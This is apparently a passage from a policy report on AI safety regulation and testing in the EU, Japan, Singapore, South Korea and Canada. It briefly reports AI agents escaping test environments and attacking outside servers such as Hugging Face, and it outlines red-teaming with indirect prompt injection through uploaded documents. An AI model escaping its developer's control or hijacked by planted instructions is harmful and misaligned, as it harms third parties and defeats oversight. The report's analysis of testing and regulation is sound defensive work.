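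### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence is that the agents were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market.

A Commission official accepted part of this argument, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This is a sensible policy but a doubtful reading of the text, because the exemption depends on whether the company has put the model on the market, and an agent breaking into a company's servers does not meet that condition.

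Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger argument, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as from its sale or use. That wording would mean very little if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources seem to have this argument in mind when they describe the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument works best for a model that the company later sells. It is much weaker for one that the company keeps in the laboratory, though such a model can do just as much damage if it escapes.

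Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the power to impose fines began on 2 August. A court might reject a fine for earlier conduct, even though the underlying duties already applied. The Commission would probably find it easier to penalize later conduct, such as incomplete answers to its questions or a failure to repair the safeguards.

### How the Code of Practice came about

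The Act requires a provider to evaluate a model for systemic risk but does not explain how to do so or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers may sign, is meant to supply this detail.

The AI Office organised the drafting and appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly from universities, to write the code. They worked through comments from more than 1,000 participants. Drafting began in September 2024, and the code went through three public drafts. The final version was due in May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, three weeks before the duties applied. The Commission and the member states' representatives on the AI Board then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance.

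Drafting the code took ten months, far less time than an ISO committee takes. The chairs did not need a consensus or a ballot, so no group of participants could hold up the text by refusing to agree. Only the Commission, which had chosen the chairs, could overrule them. Developers had an advantage over most participants because they attended separate workshops with the chairs. Campaign groups objected to these workshops.

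The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to models with systemic risk. Its ten commitments allow officials to check the frameworks that companies promised at Seoul. A signatory first writes its framework. For each model, it then identifies the risks and tests for them, always including the four dangers named in the Office's 2025 tender. If the risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

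The company reports all this to the AI Office in a *model report*, normally by the time it releases the model. Independent evaluators must also test the model unless the company can show that the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or that the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

Like California's SB 53, the Code has the weakness of letting each company set its own limit on acceptable risk. Unlike California, the Office can question that limit without waiting for a company to break a promise. To do so effectively, it must be able to check what companies report. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission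 to follow its requests with every further step the law allows.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first signatories in August 2025. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026. By September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 that had signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Since April, the list had lost eight names and gained one. The eight belonged to small organisations, so the fall does not mean that frontier developers are leaving.

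xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. It complained in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Its objection was not to codes as such, since in July 2026 it joined the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content, as Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reported. No Chinese developer is on the list.

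Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies with the Act, but does not exempt it from any of the Act's requirements. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. The Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account if it imposes a fine.

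The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, which makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. The Commission also warns that a company that does not sign may receive more requests for information, because the Office will know less about how it works.

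### One incident at Anthropic and one at Meta

Suppose Anthropic and Meta each have a model with systemic risk on the European market. On 1 March 2027, each discovers that an agent running on its model has broken into a Dutch logistics company's network and copied customer records. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

Anthropic signed the Code, which requires a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, in this case by 6 March. Until it resolves the incident, Anthropic must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. If the first report arrives on 20 March, the Office can cite a deadline that Anthropic accepted.

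Meta has no fixed deadline. If it reports on 20 March, the Office has to argue that 19 days is an undue delay, and Meta can answer that it needed the time to find out what the agent had done. The Office will probably cite the Code as evidence of good practice, but Meta never agreed to it.

Meta could also argue that it had nothing to report. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A theft of customer records might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, or it might not qualify at all. The Code specifically includes cybersecurity breaches, so Meta's complaint that the Code goes beyond the law has some basis on this point.

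Both companies face the same maximum fine. Anthropic has a clearer idea of what to do than Meta, which has more room to argue but also faces more questions from the Office. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a company with many lawyers.

### Harmonised standards for high-risk systems

The Act allows companies to rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard exists. Following such a standard gives a company a presumption of conformity, which signing the Code does not. But so far, the European standards bodies have been working on a different part of the Act.

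That part deals with high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or forms part of a medical device. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. The request covered ten subjects and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The two bodies gave the work to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

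JTC 21 missed the deadline. It could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own aims, while the Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a bank may see little risk to itself if its software wrongly rejects a few hundred applicants, even if the rejections seriously harm them. The committee had to write much of the text from scratch, on subjects where there was little established practice for its members to agree on.

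In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to save time, giving several delayed drafts to small groups of experts and allowing a standard to be published after a successful enquiry ballot without a separate final vote. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public enquiry that month, ahead of the others. When the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in November, it had not yet cited any standard under the Act in the Official Journal, so even a company that had finished its preparations could not rely on a presumption of conformity.

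The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, granted the postponement.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay shows a drawback of tying law to standards. The duties never legally depended on JTC 21, because companies may comply by other means. But legislators decided that it was unfair to enforce rules that nobody had explained, so the committee's lateness delayed the statute by sixteen months. Firms affected by the rules also sit on the committee. There is no evidence that any of them slowed the work on purpose, but they had less reason to hurry than the people the rules protect.

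EN 304 223, the security standard that began as a British code, has been published, but it too must be cited in the EU's Official Journal before complying with it gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

General-purpose models have no comparable set of drafts, because the 2023 request covered only high-risk systems. The Code's safety chapter could serve as a first draft of a standard, much as NIST hopes its zero drafts will. But JTC 21 has struggled with standards for accuracy and data quality, which engineers have studied for decades, and a standard for testing whether a model might escape its developer's control would have far less earlier work to build on. The Code will probably remain the main text for frontier developers for at least several years, and it is easier to revise than a standard.

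### Do private bodies make law?

CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and nobody elected the members of JTC 21. Critics object that the EU has given them decisions that belong to a legislature. How to format a log file is a technical question, but how much more often a hiring system may wrongly reject women than men is a political one, even if it appears in a standard as a number.

In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction*, a dispute about crushed stone, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. The ruling made it harder to rely on the usual argument that these standards are voluntary. In 2024, in a case mainly about toys, the court ruled that the public interest in knowing the law could override the copyright in harmonised standards. Standards bodies have traditionally sold these texts, so a person affected by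 a rule might have had to pay to read it.

A better reply is that the Commission writes the request for standards, checks the finished text, and can refuse to cite it in the Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a standard. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Act allows the Commission to write *common specifications* for high-risk systems itself, which give the same presumption of conformity.

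These controls matter, but they work best against an obviously bad text. An official who receives hundreds of pages after years of delay, while companies wait for them, will find it hard to reject them over one disputed threshold. The charge therefore seems justified where a standard would decide how much unfairness or danger people must accept, and much less so where it explains how to measure them. Legislators could answer most of the charge by setting such limits themselves and leaving measurement to the committees. They avoided this in the AI Act, partly because they could not agree on the limits either.

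### Industry's weight in the committee

Critics also argue that industry dominates the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the JTC 21 members it had identified came from companies or consultancies. Participation is unpaid and can take up several days a month for years, which a large company can treat as a business expense but a charity with five employees usually cannot.

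Defenders reply that national standards bodies vote, not companies, and that these bodies are supposed to consult widely at home. The EU also pays for organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms to take part in European standards work. Companies also employ many of the people who know how to build the systems, so a committee without them might write requirements that engineers could not meet.

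Expertise is a fair reason to include engineers, but not to give them a majority. The point about votes matters less than it appears to, because the working groups settle most disagreements before any ballot. Those groups consist of whoever has time to attend. The consumer and labour organisations can speak there, but they have no vote later if the group ignores them.

The Code's drafters avoided some of this by putting independent academics in charge. Companies could lobby the chairs but not outvote them, and everyone could compare successive drafts. The Commission could use the same method for standards that affect fundamental rights, by paying independent editors and publishing the reasons for rejecting comments. CEN and CENELEC would have to accept less control over their procedure, but they are in a poor position to refuse after missing the 2025 deadline and asking for shortcuts.

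## Japan and Singapore: testing guides matched to standards

Japan and Singapore have taken a lighter approach than the EU. Their governments publish tests that companies can run on their own AI products, along with documents showing how the tests correspond to frameworks such as NIST's, so that a company can test once and show the results to customers in several countries. The tests are voluntary, so their value depends on how many companies use them.

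### A coordinating office in Tokyo

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced Japan's AI safety institute in December 2023. It opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), with Akiko Murakami as director, according to *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a notice from METI, the economy ministry that oversees the agency. In Mynavi News' *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026), deputy director Kenji Hiramoto said the institute opened quickly because ministries were already writing the AI Guidelines for Business, Japan's general advice to companies that develop, provide or use AI.

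The Japan AI Safety Institute has no statute of its own. The Cabinet Office and other ministries set its direction, and it studies testing methods and drafts guidance for them. Thirteen ministries and agencies take part, from defence to agriculture, together with five technical bodies. This gives the institute contacts across the government but also slows the work. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute called itself a "virtual organization" whose participants follow different rules for handling information, and admitted that its layers of governance made quick responses difficult.

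Japan's government has promised several times to enlarge its AI safety institute. In November 2025 The Japan News' *AI Safety Agency to Triple Staff to Bolster Defenses Against ‘Backdoors’* (2025) reported a plan to increase the staff from about 30 people to about 100, with ¥8.8 billion in the supplementary budget for this and other measures. A cabinet plan in December called for immediately doubling the staff. In March 2026 the institute still had about 30 people, a third of them part-time. It blamed a shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil service pay, which a larger budget alone would not fix.

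The government also wants the expanded institute to start checking foreign models for backdoors, which would let an outsider into a system, and for features that could manipulate users' political views. On 14 July 2026 the cabinet revised its AI policy, citing the growing threat of cyberattacks after models such as Claude Mythos, and again called for a much stronger institute. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that ministers wanted the institute to work with foreign governments and AI developers.

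Access to such models remains a problem. The Japanese institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. But when Anthropic announced Mythos the following April, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In March 2026, the Japanese institute still listed testing frontier models for misuse as future work. Its findings so far therefore come mainly from trying out methods, including in joint exercises with other institutes, rather than from examining unreleased models for its own government.

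### A law with few duties

Japan's AI promotion act took full effect on 1 September 2025. *AI Regulation and Risk Management*, an overview from that year, describes it as a law that promotes AI and carries no penalties. Companies have a general duty to cooperate with government measures, but they need no permission to release a model and face no fine under the act for withholding one from testers.

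Article 16 allows the government to investigate harmful uses of AI, and the institute plans to give technical support in cases such as deepfakes and copyright infringement. The government can then offer guidance or advice. A company that ignores it may get bad publicity, and other laws, such as copyright law, still apply. Unlike the EU AI Office, the institute cannot demand access to a model. Article 18 provides for the cabinet's AI plan, in which ministers promised to double the institute's staff, though the promise, like most government plans, has little legal force.

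### What a Japanese developer should test

The institute published its main guide to evaluation in September 2024. The current version, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), dates from 7 July 2026. It covers systems built on large language models and sets out ten "perspectives" for these systems in general and two more for AI agents. Each perspective comes with a desired result and examples of checks. The table gives a selection, taken partly from the Japan AI Safety Institute's 2025 English edition.

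| Perspective | Example of a check |
|---|---|
| Harmful output | Does the system refuse when text and an image look harmless separately but are harmful together? |
| Manipulation | Can users tell that a machine produced what they are reading? |
| Fairness | Does an answer stay the same when only an irrelevant personal attribute changes? |
| Privacy | Does the system refuse to give the name and address of a person in a photograph? |
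| Security | Can an agent reach only the information and tools it needs? |
| Robustness | Does the system correct a false statement that accompanies an image? |
| Autonomous behaviour of agents | Can operators observe and control high-risk actions, such as deleting files? |

The other perspective for agents covers how they interact with outside systems, including whether they send harmful requests or leak confidential information. The institute's researchers developed the agent material by collecting more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 publications and sorting them by impact and by the part of the system concerned. The agents that broke out of British and American tests that summer would have failed on both new perspectives.

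A developer can follow the guide without learning whether its product is safe enough. In one check, the evaluator measures the toxicity of the system's output and decides whether the score is a problem, but the institute does not say what score would be too high. One reason to leave this open is that offensive language matters more in a children's tutor than in a tool for studying hate speech. But two developers can then get the same score and reach opposite conclusions, as they can under NIST's framework.

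The main evaluators are also the managers responsible for building or supplying the system. The institute says outside experts can make the assessment more objective, but leaves the company to decide whether to involve them. The guide does not cover wider effects on society, beyond the product's users and the systems it interacts with directly.

### Red-teaming a chatbot, step by step

The second guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), explains how to attack one's own system. The institute revised it after trying the method on a system that searches documents before answering, a design that Japanese companies are likely to use. The process has 15 steps in three stages: planning, attacking, and reporting and improvement.

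Suppose an insurer wants to release a chatbot that searches customers' claim files. It first appoints a red team, hiring outside experts if it lacks the right skills, sets a budget and agrees whom to call if the exercise breaks something. The team then chooses a risk, such as one customer obtaining another's medical records, and works out how an attacker might cause it. The attacker could use *indirect prompt injection*, uploading a document that contains a hidden instruction for the chatbot. The US centre tested agent hijacking that used the same method.

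The team starts with individual prompts and then attacks the complete system, including its filters and document search. A model that withholds a record in conversation may still include it in an automatic summary. The team keeps a log throughout. Afterwards it deletes its temporary accounts and restores any protection it switched off, so that the test does not leave the insurer more exposed.

The last stage gives a lot of control to the people whose work is being tested. The attackers write a report and check its facts with the system's managers where necessary. According to a summary by the Japan AI Safety Institute, the managers then write the final report and the improvement plan. They know the system best, but they may also have a launch date to meet. The insurer could reduce this conflict of interest by sending its directors the attackers' original report along with the final one. It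 should also repeat the attack after making repairs, as the institute recommends where necessary.

Both guides require some expertise, because someone has to turn their general questions into test data. In September 2025 the institute released an open-source tool with ready-made tests and data to make this easier. Two months later The Japan News reported that the institute could not develop its own evaluation tools as its British counterpart does. That was fair only if it meant tools for finding dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

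### The crosswalks with NIST

The Japan AI Safety Institute's first output was a comparison of Japanese and American terms, released on 30 April 2024. A comparison of concepts followed on 18 September, according to the institute's *Overview of the AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024). Both match NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business.

The terminology table, NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, lists the American definitions of words such as "reliability" and "robustness" beside the corresponding Japanese principles. This prevents misunderstandings in which a supplier and a customer both promise "safety" but mean different things by it.

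NIST's *Crosswalk 2* covers 39 topics and notes differences between the American and Japanese texts on six of them. For example, both texts cover the risk of attacks on AI systems, but the American one puts more emphasis on red-teaming. For retiring a system, NIST emphasises shutting it down safely, while the Japanese guidelines focus on what to tell the people affected. A company that knows one text can use the table to find what it would have to add for the other. Japan's institute addressed the difference on red-teaming in the same month by publishing the first edition of its own guide.

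The remaining 33 topics carry the comment "No differences noted". A footnote defines this as no *major* conceptual difference, and some of the matches are loose. For example, the table pairs NIST's topic of risky emergent behaviour, where a system develops a dangerous tendency that nobody intended, with the Japanese principle on security, which is about preventing outsiders from tampering with a system. A firm could follow that principle by protecting its model against tampering, yet never look for dangers that the model developed by itself.

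The crosswalk mainly saves exporters reading time. It does not make a Japanese test result valid in the United States, because neither text has a passing score and neither government has agreed to accept the other's results. Such an agreement would require much more precise tests than these documents contain.

### Japan's work in ISO committees

Japan's institute has a more visible role in formal standards work than most of its counterparts. Members of its standards team serve as secretaries for the Japanese committees that follow SC 42. They prepare the review of the drafts that Japan votes on. The institute also attended both of SC 42's general meetings in the year to March 2026.

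Team members have chaired the committees drafting two Japanese standards, JIS Q 42005 and JIS Q 42006. These correspond to ISO/IEC standards on assessing the effects of an AI system and on the bodies that audit AI management systems. The Japanese standards are based on the ISO/IEC texts, so this work makes international standards easier to use in Japan but does not show that the institute shaped them. The institute's plans for the coming years include Japan's first international standard in its field, so by its own account it did not yet have one.

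The main ambition of Japan's institute is *joint certification*, in which a certificate would show both that a product passed a test and that the company controls later changes to it. Conventional products stay much the same after approval, but a supplier may change an AI system every few weeks, so a product test can be out of date after the next update. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the company's procedures, not the product. The institute has discussed joint certification with standards officials in Europe. SC 42 and ISO's committee on conformity assessment are working on a related framework, ISO/IEC 42007.

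The proposal addresses a weakness in the current system, but it will not work without agreed product tests. An auditor can check whether a company properly approved an update long before anyone knows how to check whether the updated agent is safe. If certifiers started with the procedures and left the product test vague, customers could easily assume the certificate proves more than the auditor had established.

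### The Hiroshima code and its reports

Japan has had more influence abroad through the Hiroshima AI Process, which it started in 2023 as chair of the G7 group of rich democracies. That October the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's eleven actions include testing for risks before and after release, reporting what a system can and cannot do, protecting it from theft, and supporting international standards.

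In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting scheme for the code. A participating organisation answers a common questionnaire in seven parts:

1. how it identifies and evaluates risks;
2. how it manages them and protects its systems;
3. what it publishes about advanced AI;
4. how it governs itself and handles incidents;
5. how it labels AI-generated content;
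6. what safety research it supports;
7. how it promotes wider human interests.

The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. Participation is voluntary, and there is no penalty for staying out.

The OECD analysed the twenty reports in September 2025. It found that organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods, including AI-assisted testing and attacks on their own systems. Large technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, especially for judging risks to society as a whole. Apart from some of those companies, few organisations used watermarks or other technical means of showing where content came from.

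These findings are self-reported. A large company may have better practices than a small one, or just more people to write the answers. The twenty organisations also volunteered, and companies with practices they wanted to hide had good reason not to join. The analysis is therefore a poor guide to what AI developers do in general, although the result on watermarks is more credible because it reflects badly on many of those who reported.

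The common questionnaire is still an improvement on the company frameworks promised at Seoul, which each signatory organised as it liked, because researchers can compare answers to the same question and see whether they change between rounds. But a company can truthfully report for years that it "conducts red-teaming" while doing less testing. The comparison would be more useful if the OECD asked for details that outsiders could check, such as the date of the last external test and what the company fixed afterwards.

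### Singapore's university institute

In May 2024, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the National Research Foundation. It does technical research, while IMDA deals with companies and writes most of the practical guidance. The designation was an administrative decision, and Singapore has no general AI statute.

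IMDA regulates telecommunications and media and also promotes the digital industry. Its legal powers over licensees do not cover its AI testing framework, so a developer can ignore the framework without breaking a rule. IMDA's dual role helps a voluntary programme in some ways, because IMDA knows the companies and can offer them help with their products. It also gives IMDA a reason to choose tests that companies will find convenient.

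Singapore lacked early access to Mythos too, and its public testing has concentrated on regional problems. IMDA organises a red-teaming challenge in which people from several Asian countries look for cultural bias and other failures in language models. Japan's institute brought private security companies to the January 2026 session. Red-teaming of this kind can find a stereotype in Thai or Tamil that an English-language test would miss, but it does not measure how common the stereotype is, because participants choose prompts to expose failures.

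### One fairness item in AI Verify

AI Verify, which IMDA launched in 2022, is Singapore's best-known testing framework. It covers eleven principles, such as fairness, security and human oversight. Companies complete process checks on all of them and run technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. IMDA released the software as open source in 2023 and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it. The original tests suit conventional prediction models, so the foundation later added Project Moonshot for language models. Japan's institute lists Moonshot among the tools a red team can use.

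Suppose a bank wants to test whether its loan model treats men and women fairly. It runs the model on the records of past borrowers, whose repayment history it knows.

| Past borrowers | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid their loans | 500 | 500 |
| Repaid, but the model would have refused them | 50 (10%) | 95 (19%) |
| Defaulted, but the model would have approved them | 50 | 45 |

The model is fair by one measure, because the default rate among approved borrowers is 10% for both men and women. It would have approved 500 men, of whom 50 defaulted, and 450 women, of whom 45 defaulted. But it would also have refused reliable women almost twice as often as reliable men. The bank cannot settle whether the model is fair by calculating more precisely, because the two measures concern different kinds of unfairness.

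The process checks require the bank to record which measure it chose and why it suits the product, and to keep documents that support the answer. The software combines these answers with the test results in a report for managers, customers or an auditor. Readers can then object that the bank chose the measure that made its model look best. AI Verify does not set an acceptable gap between men and women, and IMDA warns that a tested system may still be biased or unsafe.

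IMDA and NIST published a crosswalk between their frameworks in October 2023, six months before Japan published its first, and Singapore later added one for ISO/IEC 42001. The bank's work on fairness corresponds to an item under the "measure" function of NIST's framework. The bank's record of how it chose and approved its fairness measure could help an ISO auditor check that it assesses risks in an orderly way, though the 19% figure has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001.

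The crosswalks link AI Verify to standards that other bodies wrote, but they do not submit a Singaporean text to a standards committee. SC 42 was due to hold its spring 2026 general meeting in Singapore, but hosting does not give a country an extra vote.

### Lessons from the assurance pilot

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations, from fields such as healthcare and finance, had working applications, so the testers had to test the whole product and not just the model inside it. The organisers published four main lessons that May.

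Testers first had to decide what mattered in each application, which often took considerable effort. A general benchmark is little help to a hospital that wants to know whether a summary of a patient's notes leaves out an allergy. Suitable test data was also scarce, and testers often had to create it, sometimes using AI.

The third lesson was to test the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. If the hospital's system gives the wrong dose, the search tool may have found the wrong document or the model may have misread the right one, and each fault needs a different fix. Finally, testers often needed another language model to grade the answers, because people could not read thousands of them. The organisers advised caution with such graders. A human expert has to check a sample of the grades, or the tester may be measuring the grader's mistakes.

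These lessons are sensible and apply equally to the Japanese guides. They also show the limits of a standard test for AI applications, because much of the work lay in finding out what could go wrong in a particular product. A standard can require this work but cannot do it for the tester. The pilot is weaker evidence about demand, because the participants volunteered and had government support. IMDA turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025.

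### Who uses the guides?

Neither country has good evidence of how far its guides have changed what companies do. The available numbers mostly count publications and participants.

| | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Companies involved in developing the tools | About 10 in a group that reviews the institute's software | 10 organisations tried AI Verify or commented on it before its 2022 launch |
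| Wider participation | More than 30 organisations in working groups on subjects such as robotics and healthcare | 17 users of AI and 16 testing firms in the 2025 pilot |
| Clearest documented use | A ministry committee on AI security used the institute's list of known attacks as reference material | Outside firms tested working products in the pilot |

Singapore's evidence is somewhat better than Japan's because its pilot tested products that people used. But the number of participants does not show how many would have tested their products anyway, or how many kept testing afterwards. Japan's institute reported that about 100 people attended a public meeting on its software, which shows interest but not use. Download counts would not prove much either, since a developer can download a tool and never run it.

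The institute in Tokyo has also spread its small staff over many publications. In the six months to March 2026 it issued a guide to AI incidents, another to data quality and two for chief AI officers, a post that Hiramoto said around 40% of Japanese companies might already have. Such guides may well be more useful to an ordinary company than advice on frontier models, but writing each new one leaves the staff less time to find out whether anybody follows the old ones.

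In Japan, the IPA has surveyed companies about AI since 2024, including on how well suppliers explain their systems. At fairly low cost, it could add two questions asking whether the company has used either of the institute's guides and what it changed as a result. The answers would be self-reported, but repeated surveys would at least show a trend. Singapore could ask the pilot's 17 organisations whether they have since paid for another test, which would be harder to exaggerate.

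## South Korea, Canada, India and China: four other charters

South Korea, Canada, India and China all gave the work of an AI safety institute to existing organisations, but of different kinds. South Korea put its institute in a state research laboratory and then wrote it into law. Canada gave more than half of its institute's money to a charity that funds university research. India runs its institute from a government programme that assigns projects to universities and companies. China presents a group of universities, laboratories and think tanks as its counterpart to these institutes.

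### South Korea: an institute with its own article

Lee Jong-ho, then South Korea's science minister, announced in May 2024 that the country would open an AI safety institute at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). The institute opened that November. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, confirming an institute that was already operating, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

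The Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Article 12 of the official English version (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) is headed "AI Safety Institute". ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank, describes the institute's tasks under that article as analysing risks, developing standards and technologies for safety evaluation, and cooperating with other countries. The institute answers to the science ministry. Neither the British institute nor the US centre is covered by a comparable article of law. A Korean minister who wanted to abolish the institute's role would need parliament's approval.

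The law does not guarantee the institute enough people. In September 2026 Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* reported that only six of its staff did technical evaluations, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The British figure may include other employees, since the British institute itself reports a technical staff of more than 100, but the Korean team is still far smaller. Edaily found that the Korean institute's budget and computing power also fell far short of those in Britain, the United States and Japan. The government did not lack money for AI in general, since ITIF put its 2026 AI budget at 10.1 trillion won, three times the previous year's.

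### What the AI Basic Act requires of large models

Article 32 imposes safety duties on companies whose models exceed a threshold of computing power used in training. The ministry set it at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's and ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A common rule of thumb gives an idea of the size. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, or fragment of text, so a model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs

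6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is just over the Korean threshold. A model a fifth of that size, trained on the same text, would pass the European threshold but not the Korean one.

A company above the threshold has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up incident management, and report the results to the ministry. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* adds that the ministry's draft notice combined the computing threshold with further risk-based criteria. Korean officials called these duties a world first, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. This is doubtful, because the EU's duties for such models had already applied for five months and California's for three weeks.

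ITIF wants to drop the threshold, arguing that computing power is a poor predictor of risk. It proposes that parliament authorise the institute to test models already in use, track failures and publish its findings. This would give the public better evidence than a developer's own report. But tests after release come too late for some dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, and a developer knows how much computing power it is using long before anyone can test the model. The two methods would work better together: developers above the threshold would have to report, and the institute would check a selection of the reports.

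### Little enforcement, and none by the institute

South Korea's science ministry can investigate a company and order it to comply. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists disobeying such an order and refusing a government inspection among the grounds for a fine. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* reports a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,300. The EU can fine a large developer tens of thousands of times as much. A big developer will therefore comply with the Korean Act mainly to protect its reputation and its relations with the government.

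Even that fine is mostly theoretical for now. The US International Trade Administration describes a grace period of at least a year, during which the ministry will generally put off investigations and fines except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents that aim for an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The title's criticism is fair about penalties, but the duties already apply, and companies have to use the grace period to set up their procedures.

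The institute supplies expertise and has no enforcement powers, either during the grace period or after it. If an AI system caused a death in 2026 and the ministry used its exception to investigate, the institute could examine the model, but the ministry would issue any order. Officials expect the institute to oversee assessments of safety and trustworthiness, so it would help judge whether a company's measures are good enough.

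Slashdot also reports that officials may extend the grace period depending on how international standards and market conditions develop. The EU has already postponed its high-risk rules because a standards committee was late. If South Korea also waits for international standards, companies that dislike the Act will have another reason to let the standards work drag on.

In August 2026 the South Korean government also approved seven nonbinding ethics principles, including safety and transparency. Companies still objected to the one that encourages them to disclose protected material in their training data, and one manager feared it would influence later regulation, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's new AI ethics principles spark industry concerns over data disclosure*. California's history of voluntary commitments suggests that this fear is reasonable.

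Amendments to the Act were due to take full effect on 21 July. They include a scheme to identify AI products that public buyers should consider first, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). If the ministry required a safety test for that preference, the institute's work would matter to companies that have little to fear from the fine. The ministry has also opened an early review of the whole Act, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*, so the current duties may not last.

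### The Korean institute's access and results

On 17 June 2026 the institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI on the safety of the most advanced models and on cooperation in high-risk fields. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*, reported that the memorandum extended an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and the ministry to cover safety. A memorandum makes it easier to work with the company, but six evaluators could make only limited use of an early model, because testers need time to build the tasks and attack the safeguards, and the developer may want an answer within weeks.

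In October the institute was still building a national system for evaluating AI safety, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. The article also describes Selectstar, a private Korean firm that designs tests for the AI services companies use. Private firms can test ordinary products such as customer-service chatbots, which would free the institute to test the few models whose failure could hurt people who never chose to use them.

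The "standards" in Article 12 are criteria and methods for testing. The Act covers formal standardisation separately, in Article 14, and no text by the institute is known to have become an international standard.

### Canada: money for researchers

Canada announced its institute on 12 November 2024, funded with C$50 million over five years that the government had promised in April. Its initials are CAISI, which the US centre also adopted seven months later. The industry ministry leads the institute, and its work has two branches. The National Research Council, which runs government laboratories, carries out projects on government priorities such as cybersecurity and national security. CIFAR, a charity that funds research across universities, received C$27 million for the other branch, according to its *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024).

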